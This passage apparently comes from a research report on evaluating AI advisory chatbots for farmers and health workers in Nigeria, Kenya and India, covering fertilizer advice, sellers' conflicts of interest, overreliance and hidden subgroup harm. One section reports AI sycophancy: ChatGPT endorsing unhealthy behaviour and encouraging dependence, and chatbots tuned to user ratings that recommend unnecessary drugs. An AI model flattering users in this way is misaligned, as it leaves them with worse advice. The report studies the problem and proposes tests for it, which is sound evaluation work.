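Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues (2021), in *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance*, tested the effect of telling farmers about expected returns as well as fertilizer doses. They randomly divided 99 villages in northern Nigeria, with 792 maize-growing households, into three equal groups. The comparison villages received the standard regional fertilizer recommendation. In the other two groups, extension agents used a phone or tablet to calculate a recommendation for each farmer's plot, told the farmer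 what return to expect at current prices, and left a written sheet in the local language. In one of those groups, the agents also showed how the return would vary with the price of maize after harvest. The 2018 prices were about $26 (low), $31 (middle) and $43 (high) per 100-kilo bag, based on nine years of market data.

The table shows the effects after two years, compared with the standard recommendation. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

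| Effect per hectare (95% interval) | Plot-specific advice with one expected return | The same advice with a range of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilizer nutrients | +3 kg (−9 to 16) | +15 kg (3 to 28) |
| Maize yield | +0.19 tonnes (0.04 to 0.33) | +0.37 tonnes (0.23 to 0.52) |
| Production costs | +$27 (4 to 50) | +$41 (17 to 65) |
| Net revenue | +$24 (−11 to 60) | +$68 (35 to 101) |

Farmers who saw the range invested more and earned more, even though the low price could have put them off. This result favors being honest about risk. Oyinbo and colleagues suggest that showing the uncertainty may make a recommendation more credible. But the other farmers saw only a return based on the price before planting, so the high price in the range may also have encouraged investment. The trial cannot separate the two explanations. The paper's conclusion gives the increase in fertilizer as 25%, which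 fits the farmers who had been using less than the recommended amount, but the average increase was about 15%.

The trial also reveals a weakness in profit-based advice, which will recommend too much fertilizer if it relies on results from research plots. The tool predicted yields of more than five tonnes per hectare for farmers who were harvesting about two. Oyinbo and colleagues calculate that each extra kilo of nutrients was associated with about 15 kilos of extra maize, while researchers' own trials suggested a potential of more than 40 kilos per kilo of nitrogen. If the maize in the worked example responded half as well to nitrogen, the "profitable" dose of 62.5 kilos would lose about $8 per hectare.

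Good advice may not require farmers to buy more inputs. In the Nigerian rice trial, *One Size Fits All?*, personalized advice raised profits without increasing the total amount of fertilizer farmers used. A newer trial in northern Nigeria, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, covers 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages and tests whether AI can usefully explain uncertain returns.

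Some farmers want help with something other than production. IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026) describes a study in which farmers valued digital advice more for help with selling than for help with growing. An adviser that talked only about raising yields would not meet that need. Advice also has to fit the labour a farmer has available. *Rethinking digital inclusion*, by Jones-Garcia, Singaraju and colleagues, quotes a woman in Odisha who farms alone in old age and wants advice she can act on. A practice that adds $20 to her harvest but two weeks to her weeding may be no use to her.

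### The seller's interest

The Nigerian farmers in *Try before you buy* would not pay enough to cover the cost of advice, so the money has to come from governments, donors or companies with something to sell.

In the fertilizer example, a seller who persuades a farmer to use 100 kilos of nitrogen instead of 62.5 sells $56 more per hectare, and the farmer loses $28. Across 10,000 hectares, sales rise by about $560,000 and farmers lose about $280,000. The seller can bring this about without lying, by supplying a library of manuals that recommend doses for the largest harvest or leave out manure.

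J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a Kenyan pilot in which a conflict of interest could arise. The Kenyan arm of OCP, a fertilizer company, is one of the research team's partners for both deployment and measurement, and the service works through local agents who deliver farm supplies as well as advice. This is not evidence of biased advice, and the arrangement is practical, since a farmer who is told she needs fertilizer can get it from the same person. But OCP would welcome a rise in farmers' fertilizer purchases whether or not it increased their profits, so the trial should measure profit and publish the recommended doses.

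### Advice that pleases the user

An AI adviser can also go wrong by telling people what they want to hear. Developers often train chatbots on users' ratings of replies, and people tend to like agreement. For example, some patients in urban India dismissed a chatbot that advised against medicines. If a developer adjusted that chatbot to win better ratings, it might start recommending unnecessary drugs, and satisfaction surveys would then show an improvement even though the advice had become worse.

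In a quarter of the 128 high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, ChatGPT endorsed unhealthy behaviour or encouraged the user to rely on it instead of a professional. They attribute this mainly to sycophancy, AI models' tendency to flatter and agree. Some of the users were in a mental-health crisis, and ChatGPT acted as a companion instead of suggesting professional help. The problem appeared in 37% of the high-risk conversations from Brazil but under 3% of those from Nigeria, where people seldom discussed their emotions with ChatGPT. These figures come from one person's reading of a small sample, and they combine flattery with encouraging dependence, so they do not show how common flattery is. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also cite a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, whose title states that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence".

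Flattery in farming advice would probably be less dramatic. A farmer might say he plans to double his pesticide dose because the last one failed, and the AI might call this a sensible precaution when the pest is resistant and the extra chemical is wasted.

Serving a user's goal is different from granting every request. For example, Jha and colleagues decided that their chatbot must not speculate about a fetus's gender, even if a family wants to know.

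### Tests for misalignment

Accuracy tests will usually miss misaligned advice, so evaluators can instead change one thing that should affect the advice, or one thing that should not, and check whether the advice changes.

Evaluators can test for a sponsor's influence by asking a chatbot the same 200 farm questions under different sponsors, such as a fertilizer company, a seed company and none, and comparing the doses and brands it recommends and how often it mentions a free alternative such as manure. They should ask each question several times, because the wording of replies varies. They also have to swap the document libraries, since a sponsor may influence the advice through the manuals rather than through instructions to the model. This requires the developer's cooperation, because outsiders can only compare finished services, which differ in many ways besides who pays for them.

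Evaluators can test whether a chatbot's advice is aimed at yield or profit by changing the prices. If the price of nitrogen doubled to $3 a kilo in the example above, the most profitable dose would fall from 62.5 to 25 kilos. If a chatbot recommends 100 kilos at both prices, its advice doesn't account for the farmer's costs.

They can also calculate how much money a farmer loses when the chatbot's dose differs from the most profitable one. In the example, the loss is 0.02 × (N − 62.5)² dollars per hectare. A recommendation of 75 kilos costs her only about $3, which is hardly worth correcting, while 100 kilos costs her $28. Random errors should fall on both sides of the best dose, so a chatbot that nearly always recommends too much has a systematic bias. The cause may be a sponsor, but it may equally be an old government manual written to maximise yields.

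To test for flattery, evaluators need questions in which the facts stay the same and only the user's opinion changes. One version might describe a child's cold and ask what to do, while another adds that the mother is sure he needs antibiotics. The chatbot can respond more gently to the second, but it should recommend the same treatment. Evaluators need to choose these opinions carefully, because users often know something the chatbot does not. A farmer who says fertilizer never works on her lower field may be describing a field that floods, and a good adviser would change its recommendation or ask her why.

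## Overreliance and underreliance

Advice can harm or help people only if they follow it. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Measuring them requires two rates, how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Someone who judged advice perfectly would follow right advice 100% of the time and wrong advice 0% of the time. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would follow each about 50% of the time.

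### Why one adherence rate is not enough

Evaluators often report only the share of all advice that people followed. The 60 Decibels survey of FarmerChat users, for example, shows how closely farmers' actions matched the replies, but not whether the replies were worth following.

Suppose an adviser gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user gains 1 point for each right piece she follows and loses 5 for each wrong piece she follows. Ignoring a piece doesn't change her score.

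1. A user who follows everything gains 80 points and loses 100, for a result of −20.
2. A user who follows 60% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong gains 48 and loses 50, for a result of −2.
3. A user who follows 60% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong gains 48 and loses 20, for a result of +28.

The user who ends on −2 has followed 58 pieces of advice and the one who ends on +28 has followed 52, so the user with the worse result has the higher adherence rate. An adherence rate of 58% is compatible with results ranging from a gain of 58 points, if the user followed 58 right pieces and no wrong ones, to a loss of 62, if the user followed 38 right pieces and all 20 wrong ones.

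The user whose result is −2 would gain more by following less of the wrong advice than by following more of the right advice. Her result would improve by 30 points if she followed 20% of the wrong advice instead of 50%, and by 16 points if she followed 80% of the right advice instead of 60%.

The best policy changes with the adviser's accuracy and the cost of a mistake.

| Adviser | Follows everything | Follows 60% of right, 50% of wrong | Follows 60% of right, 20% of wrong |
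|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right, a wrong piece costs 5 | −20 | −2 | +28 |
| 95 right, a wrong piece costs 5 | +70 | +44.5 | +52 |
| 95 right, a wrong piece costs 50 | −155 | −68 | +7 |

If 95 pieces of advice are right and mistakes do little harm, the user who follows all of the advice does best, and underreliance is the bigger problem. If a mistake can destroy a whole crop, only the user who can tell good advice from bad ends up better off.

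### Trust, dependence and lost skill

Overreliance is a behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good results. Trust makes people more likely to follow advice, but so does a wish to save time. A tired clinician may copy an AI's plan despite doubting it because the waiting room is full, and a farmer may trust a chatbot completely but be unable to afford the seed it recommends.

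Dependence develops over months. A farmer who calls a chatbot before every spraying and always gets the right answer has never overrelied on it, but she may still be stuck when the network fails. If she also forgets how to identify a pest she once knew, she has lost a skill. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a narrow loss, such as slower mental arithmetic among people with calculators, is less worrying because calculators are highly reliable; language models are not yet that reliable.

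Trust, overreliance and loss of skill need separate tests. A survey can measure trust, but measuring overreliance requires cases in which the advice is wrong. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to test people without the AI before and after months of use. Skill could also improve, since clinicians in the earlier Penda rollout learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared.

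### Nigeria: following a third of the advice

The AI in Abaluck and colleagues' study recommended an average of 3.75 changes per patient, and the health workers made 34% of them. The researchers also used GPT-5 to classify the recommended changes. About 53% would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would move it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

The paper's averages are enough to calculate both reliance rates.

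| Subject of the recommendation | Followed, if it brought the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Symptoms and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

Overall, the workers were barely better than chance at choosing which recommendations to follow, though they did noticeably better on medicines and on advice to patients. Their overall advantage was small partly because many of the helpful recommendations concerned symptoms and examination, and workers seldom acted on that kind, good or bad. Acting on them may have meant going back to the patient with more questions.

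The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, as the missed cases of anaemia showed, so some of the apparently poor choices may have been good. The workers also knew that a physician would treat the patient, so a mistake had little consequence for them.

Their opinions of the AI would not have revealed the problem. The researchers had trained them to expect that its feedback might be wrong, and 10 of 18 said at the end that it sometimes made errors. Yet they reported an error in only 0.5% of visits, perhaps because the form required an explanation when they did, and 17 of 19 said they trusted its advice.

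### Kenya: what "unjustified" means

In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues' panel also looked at how clinicians responded to the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

The panel judged clinicians' decisions to follow or ignore the advice, so "unjustified" covers both following bad advice and ignoring good advice.

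The main problem after red alerts was underreliance, mostly by clinicians who followed only part of the AI's advice. The panel rated 918 of the 1,000 outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Even if every decision about the other 82 was unjustified, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice that the panel approved of. Clinicians ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases. Assuming the panel never faulted anyone for fully following good advice, at least 402 of the unjustified decisions must have involved following it in part. Some omissions may have had good reasons that the record didn't show, such as a patient who could not pay for a test.

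The earlier review of 1,469 Penda records seems to show the opposite. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians acted on 22% of beneficial advice and 58% of harmful advice, which is worse than choosing at random. The 22% appears to be a share of all notes with a safety problem, including 58 cases in which the AI gave no helpful guidance. Excluding those cases raises it to about 25%, still well below the rate for harmful advice.

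Much of the gap may come from inertia. Suppose a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and leaves the prescription in place whatever the AI writes. A reviewer may conclude that she adopted harmful advice if the AI endorses the prescription, and will conclude that she ignored beneficial advice if it objects. A clinician who never read the replies would therefore seem to follow all the harmful endorsements and none of the corrections. This problem did arise in the review. An audit by Agweyu and colleagues of the 37 replies that reviewers had flagged as major safety concerns found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians made no change in response to the AI in 62% of all encounters.

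Underreliance can also begin before any advice appears. Clinicians had to press a button to consult this early version of the tool. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but that clinicians might skip it when a case looked familiar. A second opinion could help most when a case only looks familiar. Neither reliance rate counts advice that nobody requested. Clinicians' ratings did not reveal this underuse either, since 99.5% of them were a thumbs-up. The version in the later trial ran automatically, so clinicians no longer had to request advice.

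### Rajasthan: a colleague's story and an official notice

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on overreliance among community health workers. Its participants were 61 ASHAs, the village health workers who link Indian households to the public health system. Most had a middle- or high-school education, and none had used a chatbot based on a language model.

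Each woman saw four mock-ups of a WhatsApp exchange and said whether she would follow the chatbot's advice. About half of the replies were deliberately wrong. Two exchanges concerned clear questions, such as when to give a tuberculosis vaccine. The other two concerned ambiguous questions, where official guidance clashed with local circumstances. In one of these, a mother wanted to give birth in a health facility but her family objected. The correct advice was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice was to stop.

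The researchers also varied who seemed to be speaking. One chatbot gave plain information, one cited what most ASHAs in the area did, one told a story about a fellow ASHA, and one spoke on behalf of the health department.

| Style | Clear: followed right advice | Clear: followed wrong advice | Ambiguous: followed right advice | Ambiguous: followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
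| What most ASHAs do | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Health department | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

With the story-like messages, the women accepted every wrong answer in the ambiguous cases. One read that a child who missed a measles vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but the message mentioned another ASHA from her own health centre, and she decided it might be "some new update".

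Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), who worked with ASHAs in the same state, summarise the result as uncritical overreliance in ambiguous cases, but the original figures show nearly as much overreliance in clear ones. The percentages imply that women accepted 18 of 20 wrong answers in clear cases and 16 of 16 in ambiguous ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wadhwa and colleagues write that ambiguity intensified the effects of style, but across all four styles the gap between the two rates barely changed, from 26 percentage points to 24.

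The contrast between the story and the official notice is much more convincing, even with so few answers. In the ambiguous cases, the 95% interval for the rate of following wrong advice is about 79% to 100% with the story and about 0% to 34% with the notice. However, the researchers used only five questions of each kind and did not balance them perfectly across the styles.

The women said the official voice's formal tone slowed them down and reminded them of their training, which may explain why it made them more critical. It may also have given them something to check. An ASHA has studied the department's rules and can notice when a message misstates them, but she cannot check a story about a colleague. If so, the official voice might offer little protection on subjects her training never covered.

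The women's preferences were almost the reverse of what was safest. The story-telling chatbot won 53 of its 61 comparisons with other styles, and the official one won 11. A developer who asked users which style they liked best would have chosen the one in which they were least able to spot mistakes.

### Three ways to measure reliance

When researchers plant errors, as in Rajasthan, they know which answers are wrong and can include as many as they need. But Wadhwa and colleagues call the women's responses behaviour, when the women only said what they would do. The proportion of errors also matters, because people who get a wrong answer half the time may become more suspicious than users of a good service would be.

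Researchers also need to know what people would have done without the advice. Suppose 40 of 100 health workers already hold a false belief about a vaccine, and 55 accept a chatbot's answer that repeats it. The overreliance rate is 55%, but the chatbot may have misled only 15 of them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested whether wrong AI advice harms doctors' reasoning when they are free to ignore it. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked through six written cases, and those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice. Some of that difference may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A third group with no AI advice would have separated the two effects.

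Asking people for an answer both before and after the advice, as the Nigerian study did, shows what each person changed. An evaluator can then distinguish a worker who abandons a correct plan from one who was wrong from the start. However, writing down a plan first may make people think harder or cling to their first idea. The method also suits clinicians better than farmers, because a farmer who calls a chatbot because she doesn't know what is eating her beans has no first plan to record.

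Log review captures real decisions under ordinary time pressure, but reviewers have to decide afterwards what was right. Harmful advice is also rare, which makes estimates imprecise. The Kenyan figure of 58% comes from 115 harmful replies, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 67%. A clinic's records also show what the clinician did next, but a phone service's log usually ends with the reply, so the evaluator of a farm chatbot has to call the farmer to find out what happened.

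### Planting errors where mistakes are costly

Researchers should not plant dangerous errors in a live service, because a farmer could spray a field or a mother could delay a vaccination based on the false advice. Fictional cases avoid the immediate danger, but participants can still remember a false answer. The ASHA who accepted the false rule about the measles vaccine could later apply it to children she sees at work.

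Wadhwa and colleagues ended each session by explaining that some replies were deliberately wrong and that the messages from colleagues and the health department were not real. This general warning may not be enough. It would be safer to go through each wrong answer, give the right one and ask the participant to repeat it in her own words, particularly if she can't take a written sheet with her. Invented official guidance could also make people doubt genuine notices.

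Warning participants beforehand that some of the advice is wrong would be more open, but they would then look for errors, so the study would probably understate overreliance. A compromise is to tell them at the start that the researchers will withhold some details until the end.

The Nigerian study did not need to add errors to the AI's advice, because the workers responded to the AI's own mistakes and their plans never reached the patient. This design costs more than showing mock-ups, but it is a good model for testing clinical advice. A farming version could ask growers to plan the treatment of a field while an agronomist decides what to spray.

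### Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

Developers often defend imperfect AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This is partly right, because a health worker can examine the patient, ask about something the AI missed and refuse to act. In the Kenyan records, clinicians did not act on 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations.

Stopping bad advice is only useful if enough good advice gets through. The Nigerian workers rejected about 66% of the recommendations that moved them away from the physician's plan, but also 63% of those that moved them closer. The AI made 67 unhelpful recommendations for every 100 helpful ones, and the workers followed 60 unhelpful ones for every 100 helpful ones they followed. They reduced the harm mostly by following less advice of both kinds, and rejecting recommendations at random could have worked nearly as well. Abaluck and colleagues similarly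 conclude that the human in the loop did not filter out the less helpful advice.

People who know little about a subject are poorly placed to notice when advice about it is wrong. Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, asked 36 health workers in Lagos to answer patients' questions with and without ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, the typical community health worker gave 1 to the statement that she sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 2.5 for doctors and nurses. Community health workers may have had less reason to disagree, since ratings of answer quality rose most among them when they used ChatGPT. The study cannot show whether they relied on it too much, because it did not measure how often they accepted wrong answers.

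Expertise reduces overreliance on wrong AI advice but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct readings fell from 80% when the suggestion was right to 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. These were specialists reading test images, so the figures do not carry over to a village clinic, but they are a reason not to assume that trained health workers will catch an AI's errors.

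Training people about AI is sensible but probably not enough on its own. *ASHABot* (2024), a study of a chatbot for ASHAs that also involves nurse-midwives, recommends training that stresses how often such tools can be wrong. But the Pakistani physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training and still did worse with flawed advice, and the Nigerian workers had learned to expect mistakes.

People may also trust an AI's advice because they trust the person who relays it. Sehgal and colleagues showed ASHAs a chatbot built for practising difficult conversations, and several proposed playing its audio to families or asking it for clinical information. A family that knows the health worker playing the recording has good reason to think she has checked it.

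A developer who claims that human review makes a service safe should report what share of wrong advice the reviewers stop and what share of correct advice they also stop. When farmers or patients use a chatbot directly, no one else checks the advice, and they usually ask because they do not know the answer.

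## Harm hidden by averages

Advice harms a farmer if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. If her harvest falls after she follows a chatbot's advice, the advice may still have helped her if the rains failed and her neighbours lost more. A farmer who has a good year may still have been harmed, because she might have earned more without the advice.

Sometimes the cause of a loss is obvious, as when the sesame in Chuzhou died overnight after spraying. Most losses are slower and have several possible causes. A trial can estimate these losses for a group, but it can seldom show that the service left a particular member worse off, because nobody knows how she would have done without it.

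### How an average conceals losses

Suppose a service raises income by 15% for half its users and lowers it by 10% for the other half. The mean change is +2.5%. Anyone who saw only that figure would think the service helps a little and harms no one.

An average in money can look even better. If the losers used to earn $60 a month and the winners $200, the losers now earn $6 less and the winners $30 more. The average user gains $12, which is 9% of average earnings. The larger businesses dominate the average because they have more money to gain.

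*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) works out how much a trial can reveal about the share of people harmed. Suppose half the farmers who get advice have a good harvest, and so do half of those who don't. The advice may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have helped every farmer who would otherwise have had a bad harvest and harmed every farmer who would otherwise have had a good one. The trial results would be the same in both cases, so the share harmed could be anything from zero to 50%.

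Knowing more about the farmers narrows the range of possible harm. Suppose half of them have irrigated land, where 90% do well with the service and 90% do well without it, and half have dry land, where both figures are 10%. On irrigated land, only 10% do badly with the service, so it harmed at most 10% of those farmers. On dry land, only 10% would have done well without it, so it again harmed at most 10%. The service therefore harmed at most 10% of all farmers.

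Trial averages are often compatible with a wide range of harm. In Odisha, offering farmers the Ama Krushi service reduced the share who lost over half their crop from 20.8% to about 18.8%. From those two figures alone, the service could have caused no severe losses, or it could have protected all of the 20.8% who would have had them without it and caused them for a different 18.8%. The second possibility is far-fetched, but ruling it out takes knowledge of farming as well as the trial's averages.

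### A business adviser in Kenya

The clearest evidence of opposite effects comes from a trial with small businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 Kenyan business owners from May to November 2023. About a fifth of the owners worked in agriculture, while others sold food or clothes or ran internet cafés. Their profits averaged roughly $120 a month.

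The researchers recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI and surveyed them three times before the trial. They randomly assigned 322 owners to receive access to a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4. The adviser answered each question with three to five numbered suggestions, and the owner could reply with a number for more detail on one. The other 318 owners received links to business guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. The guides served as a placebo because they, too, were meant to help.

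Owners reported their revenue and profit in four more surveys over about two months, and 97% completed all four. The researchers combined these figures into a performance index. Before seeing the results, they committed to comparing owners who started above the median on that index with those who started below it. The table gives the estimates from their 2024 drafts.

| Owners | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Approximate change in revenue and profit |
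|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | +3% to +4% |
| Low performers | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −8% to −10% |
| High performers | +0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) | +15% |

The published abstract similarly reports that low performers did nearly 10% worse and that high performers may have gained over 15%.

The average effect could easily be zero. The evidence is stronger for the loss among low performers (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple tests) than for the gain among high performers (p = 0.09 after the same correction), and the confidence interval for the gain includes zero.

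This finding warrants caution because owners reported their own earnings, and two months may be too short for a new product to pay for itself. The researchers had also planned four versions of the index, and the versions that use a scale similar to percentages gave the weakest results. They set those versions aside because reports of zero earnings, including those from closed businesses, distort them. That is a good reason, but the finding would be more secure if all four versions agreed.

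### The explanation changed between drafts

In their February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues proposed that low performers did worse because they asked harder questions. Advice could do little for a failing business, they reasoned, and might cost money to carry out. High and low performers asked about the same number of questions, of similar length and quality, so the researchers compared difficulty by scoring how closely each question's wording resembled a description of a business in serious trouble. A question from a beauty shop that had lost its customers scored high, and one from a salon that wanted to add massages scored low. High performers' questions scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on average, but the interval (−0.47 to 0.04) included zero.

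Otis and colleagues dropped this explanation in a later draft. They trained a program to tell low from high performers by the questions each owner asked, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Both groups also received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions per owner, but they used it differently. Among low performers without the AI, about 40% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. Access to the AI raised that share by about 12 percentage points. High performers made more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

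Otis and colleagues printed two conversations that illustrate the difference. A low-performing milk seller asked what else to sell, tried yogurt and cheese on the AI's suggestion, and later reported that he had no reliable supplier and that customers disliked the new products. A high-performing owner of a fast-food stall asked how to beat his competitors. When the AI suggested unusual dishes, he objected that they would cost more and drive away low-income customers. He later tried one new special meal, with fair returns, before considering a whole new menu.

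The published version keeps the second explanation, which fits the evidence better but is still exploratory. The researchers turned to the text of the conversations only after the seven possible mechanisms they had planned to measure, including management practices and use of technology, showed no consistent pattern. They did not randomly assign owners to cut prices, so the trial cannot show that price cuts caused the losses. A summary of *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), the researchers' article for managers, attributes the losses to low performers' lack of judgement without any such reservation. The trial provides good evidence that the AI affected the two groups differently, but much weaker evidence of why.

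### From shopkeepers to farmers and patients

Earlier experiments with AI on narrow tasks, such as writing a press release, mostly found that weaker workers gained the most. Otis and colleagues argue that running a business differs because the user has to choose among many suggestions of mixed quality. A farmer with a sick crop faces a similar choice. She may hear four plausible remedies but have money for only one and no way to test any first. The Nigerian health workers had a similar difficulty, and followed unhelpful recommendations almost as often as helpful ones.

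*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) also found uneven gains in an experiment where people used AI to study a technical subject. Participants who were good at questioning the AI and checking its answers gained a lot, while others gained little or did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained. Giving participants conceptual maps of the subject narrowed the spread of results.

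The comparison with shopkeepers is weak in other ways. Nine in ten of the Kenyan owners had at least started college, and all used WhatsApp. A "low performer" was someone with a weak business, who might read well. The trial therefore cannot show how people with little schooling would fare.

Advice about health and farming can also be more settled than advice about business. Vaccinating a baby on time is right for nearly every family, but cutting prices can save one shop and ruin another. Some patients also have a health worker who can examine them before anyone acts on the AI's advice. The Kenyan adviser was instructed to offer several options. A service that gave one well-tested recommendation would give people fewer chances to choose badly, but a wrong recommendation would harm everyone who followed it.

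*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026) describes a registered trial of an AI tool for entrepreneurs that measures sales and profits and was due to end in November 2026. If the researchers compare weak and strong businesses, the results should help show whether the average hides harm to either group.

### Which farmers gain from phone advice

The best evidence on unequal effects in farming is more hopeful. Harigaya and Zhu (2025), in *Customized Agricultural Advisory Services for Smallholder Farmers in India*, reanalysed the Odisha trial for PxD, which built the service. The trial's plan included one comparison of effects between groups, dividing farmers by their yields before the service began. Farmers who started with low yields increased their total production.

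The comparisons in the next table were not in the plan. "Disadvantaged" means below the local median for schooling, wealth, land or village services such as banks, clinics and paved roads. The intervals are calculated from the report's standard errors.

| Disadvantage | Effect on harvest, disadvantaged farmers | Effect on harvest, other farmers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little schooling | +116 kg | +67 kg | +49 kg (−105 to 203) |
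| Low wealth | +71 kg | +113 kg | −42 kg (−204 to 121) |
| Little land | +27 kg | +150 kg | −123 kg (−275 to 28) |
| Few village services | +241 kg | −11 kg | +252 kg (78 to 425) |

Only the difference by village services is statistically clear. Perhaps farmers there had fewer other places to get advice.

Farmers with little schooling listened to about 20% less of the advice but showed no sign of gaining less from it. Harigaya and Zhu conclude that these farmers benefited as much as others, or possibly more, but the results are also compatible with a considerably smaller benefit.

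Whether poorer or better-off farmers gained more depends on the outcome measured. Poorer farmers' yields rose by 130 kg per hectare, while better-off farmers' yields fell by an estimated 36 kg. But better-off farmers seem to have gained more in total harvest. An evaluator who published only one of these outcomes could make the service look fair or unfair to the poor, depending on which one they chose.

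Farmers with little land gained less even in proportion to their harvests, about 2% compared with 5%. Harigaya and Zhu suggest that some costly practices are not profitable on a very small plot. None of the disadvantaged groups shows an average loss, but some people in each group could still have lost.

The trial offers little evidence about women. They made up only 15% of the sample, and those offered the service already had better harvests than the women in the comparison group. In PxD's separate service for coffee growers, the share of calls in which the listener heard most of the message was two to eight percentage points lower for women than for men. There was no clear gap in Odisha. These figures may miss women who hear the advice on a husband's phone.

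### What voice changes

People can use a voice service without being able to read or owning a smartphone. In Odisha, farmers with basic phones listened to more of the calls than smartphone owners did. But most farmers shared a phone, and those who did listened to about 20% fewer calls.

A poor signal excludes people too, although redialling helps. In Andhra Pradesh, where coverage is unreliable, farmers answered 30% of coffee messages on the first attempt and 46% within three attempts. In the other coffee states, redialling added only two points. The share of first-attempt calls in Odisha that farmers heard almost to the end ranged from under 5% to over 20%, depending on the hour and day. Among coffee growers in Andhra Pradesh, women lagged behind men only in the mornings, so calling later might reach more women.

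All these figures concern calls that the services made to farmers, who seldom used the hotlines. A voice chatbot is more like a hotline, because the farmer has to call and describe her problem. Evidence that weekly calls help farmers with little schooling may therefore not apply to chatbots. Language is another barrier. Some Ghanaian farmers surveyed for *Pezego-HITL* asked for spoken questions and for local languages such as Twi.

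### How to look for losses, and what it costs

Researchers can name the subgroups they will compare before they see any results. This prevents them from searching for a striking group afterwards, but they need a survey before the trial and many more participants. Suppose they split a trial into two equal halves, such as farmers with high and low yields:

1. Each half contains half the people, so the standard error of its effect is √2 times that of the overall effect.
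2. Subtracting one half's effect from the other's multiplies the error by √2 again, which makes it twice the original.
3. Sample size rises with the square of the precision required, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people.

If 2,500 farmers per group are enough to detect an average gain of 4%, it would take 10,000 per group to detect a four-percentage-point difference in gain between one half of the farmers and the other.

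Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests and no real differences, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Otis and colleagues planned three comparisons, by prior performance, gender and use of ChatGPT. The p-values were 0.01, 0.24 and 0.52. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. It multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3, the next by 3/2 and the largest by 1, giving 0.03, 0.36 and 0.52 here. The difference by prior performance therefore remained significant.

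With such a correction, researchers will miss more real differences. That matters more when they are looking for harm, because a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary follow-up study, while a missed loss leaves people using a service that makes them poorer. If a group named in advance appears to lose money, the operator should investigate even if the result is not statistically significant after the correction.

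Another method compares the whole spread of outcomes instead of the mean. Researchers might check whether the poorest tenth of farmers with the service earn less than the poorest tenth without it. Otis and colleagues compared outcomes this way and found that a handful of extreme results did not explain the difference between low and high performers. The method needs a large sample because few people are at the extremes. It can also miss individual losses. If one farmer's income rises from $50 to $100 while another's falls from $100 to $50, the spread is unchanged, although the second farmer has lost half her income.

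Researchers can also have a program search for combinations of traits that predict who gains. In the Kenyan trial, this search split participants into two halves, one with an average effect of −0.27 standard deviations and the other with +0.35. High performers were much more common in the half that gained. The search can find patterns nobody thought to name in advance, but a ministry may find it hard to act on a prediction based on many traits.

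### Gains for most, losses for some

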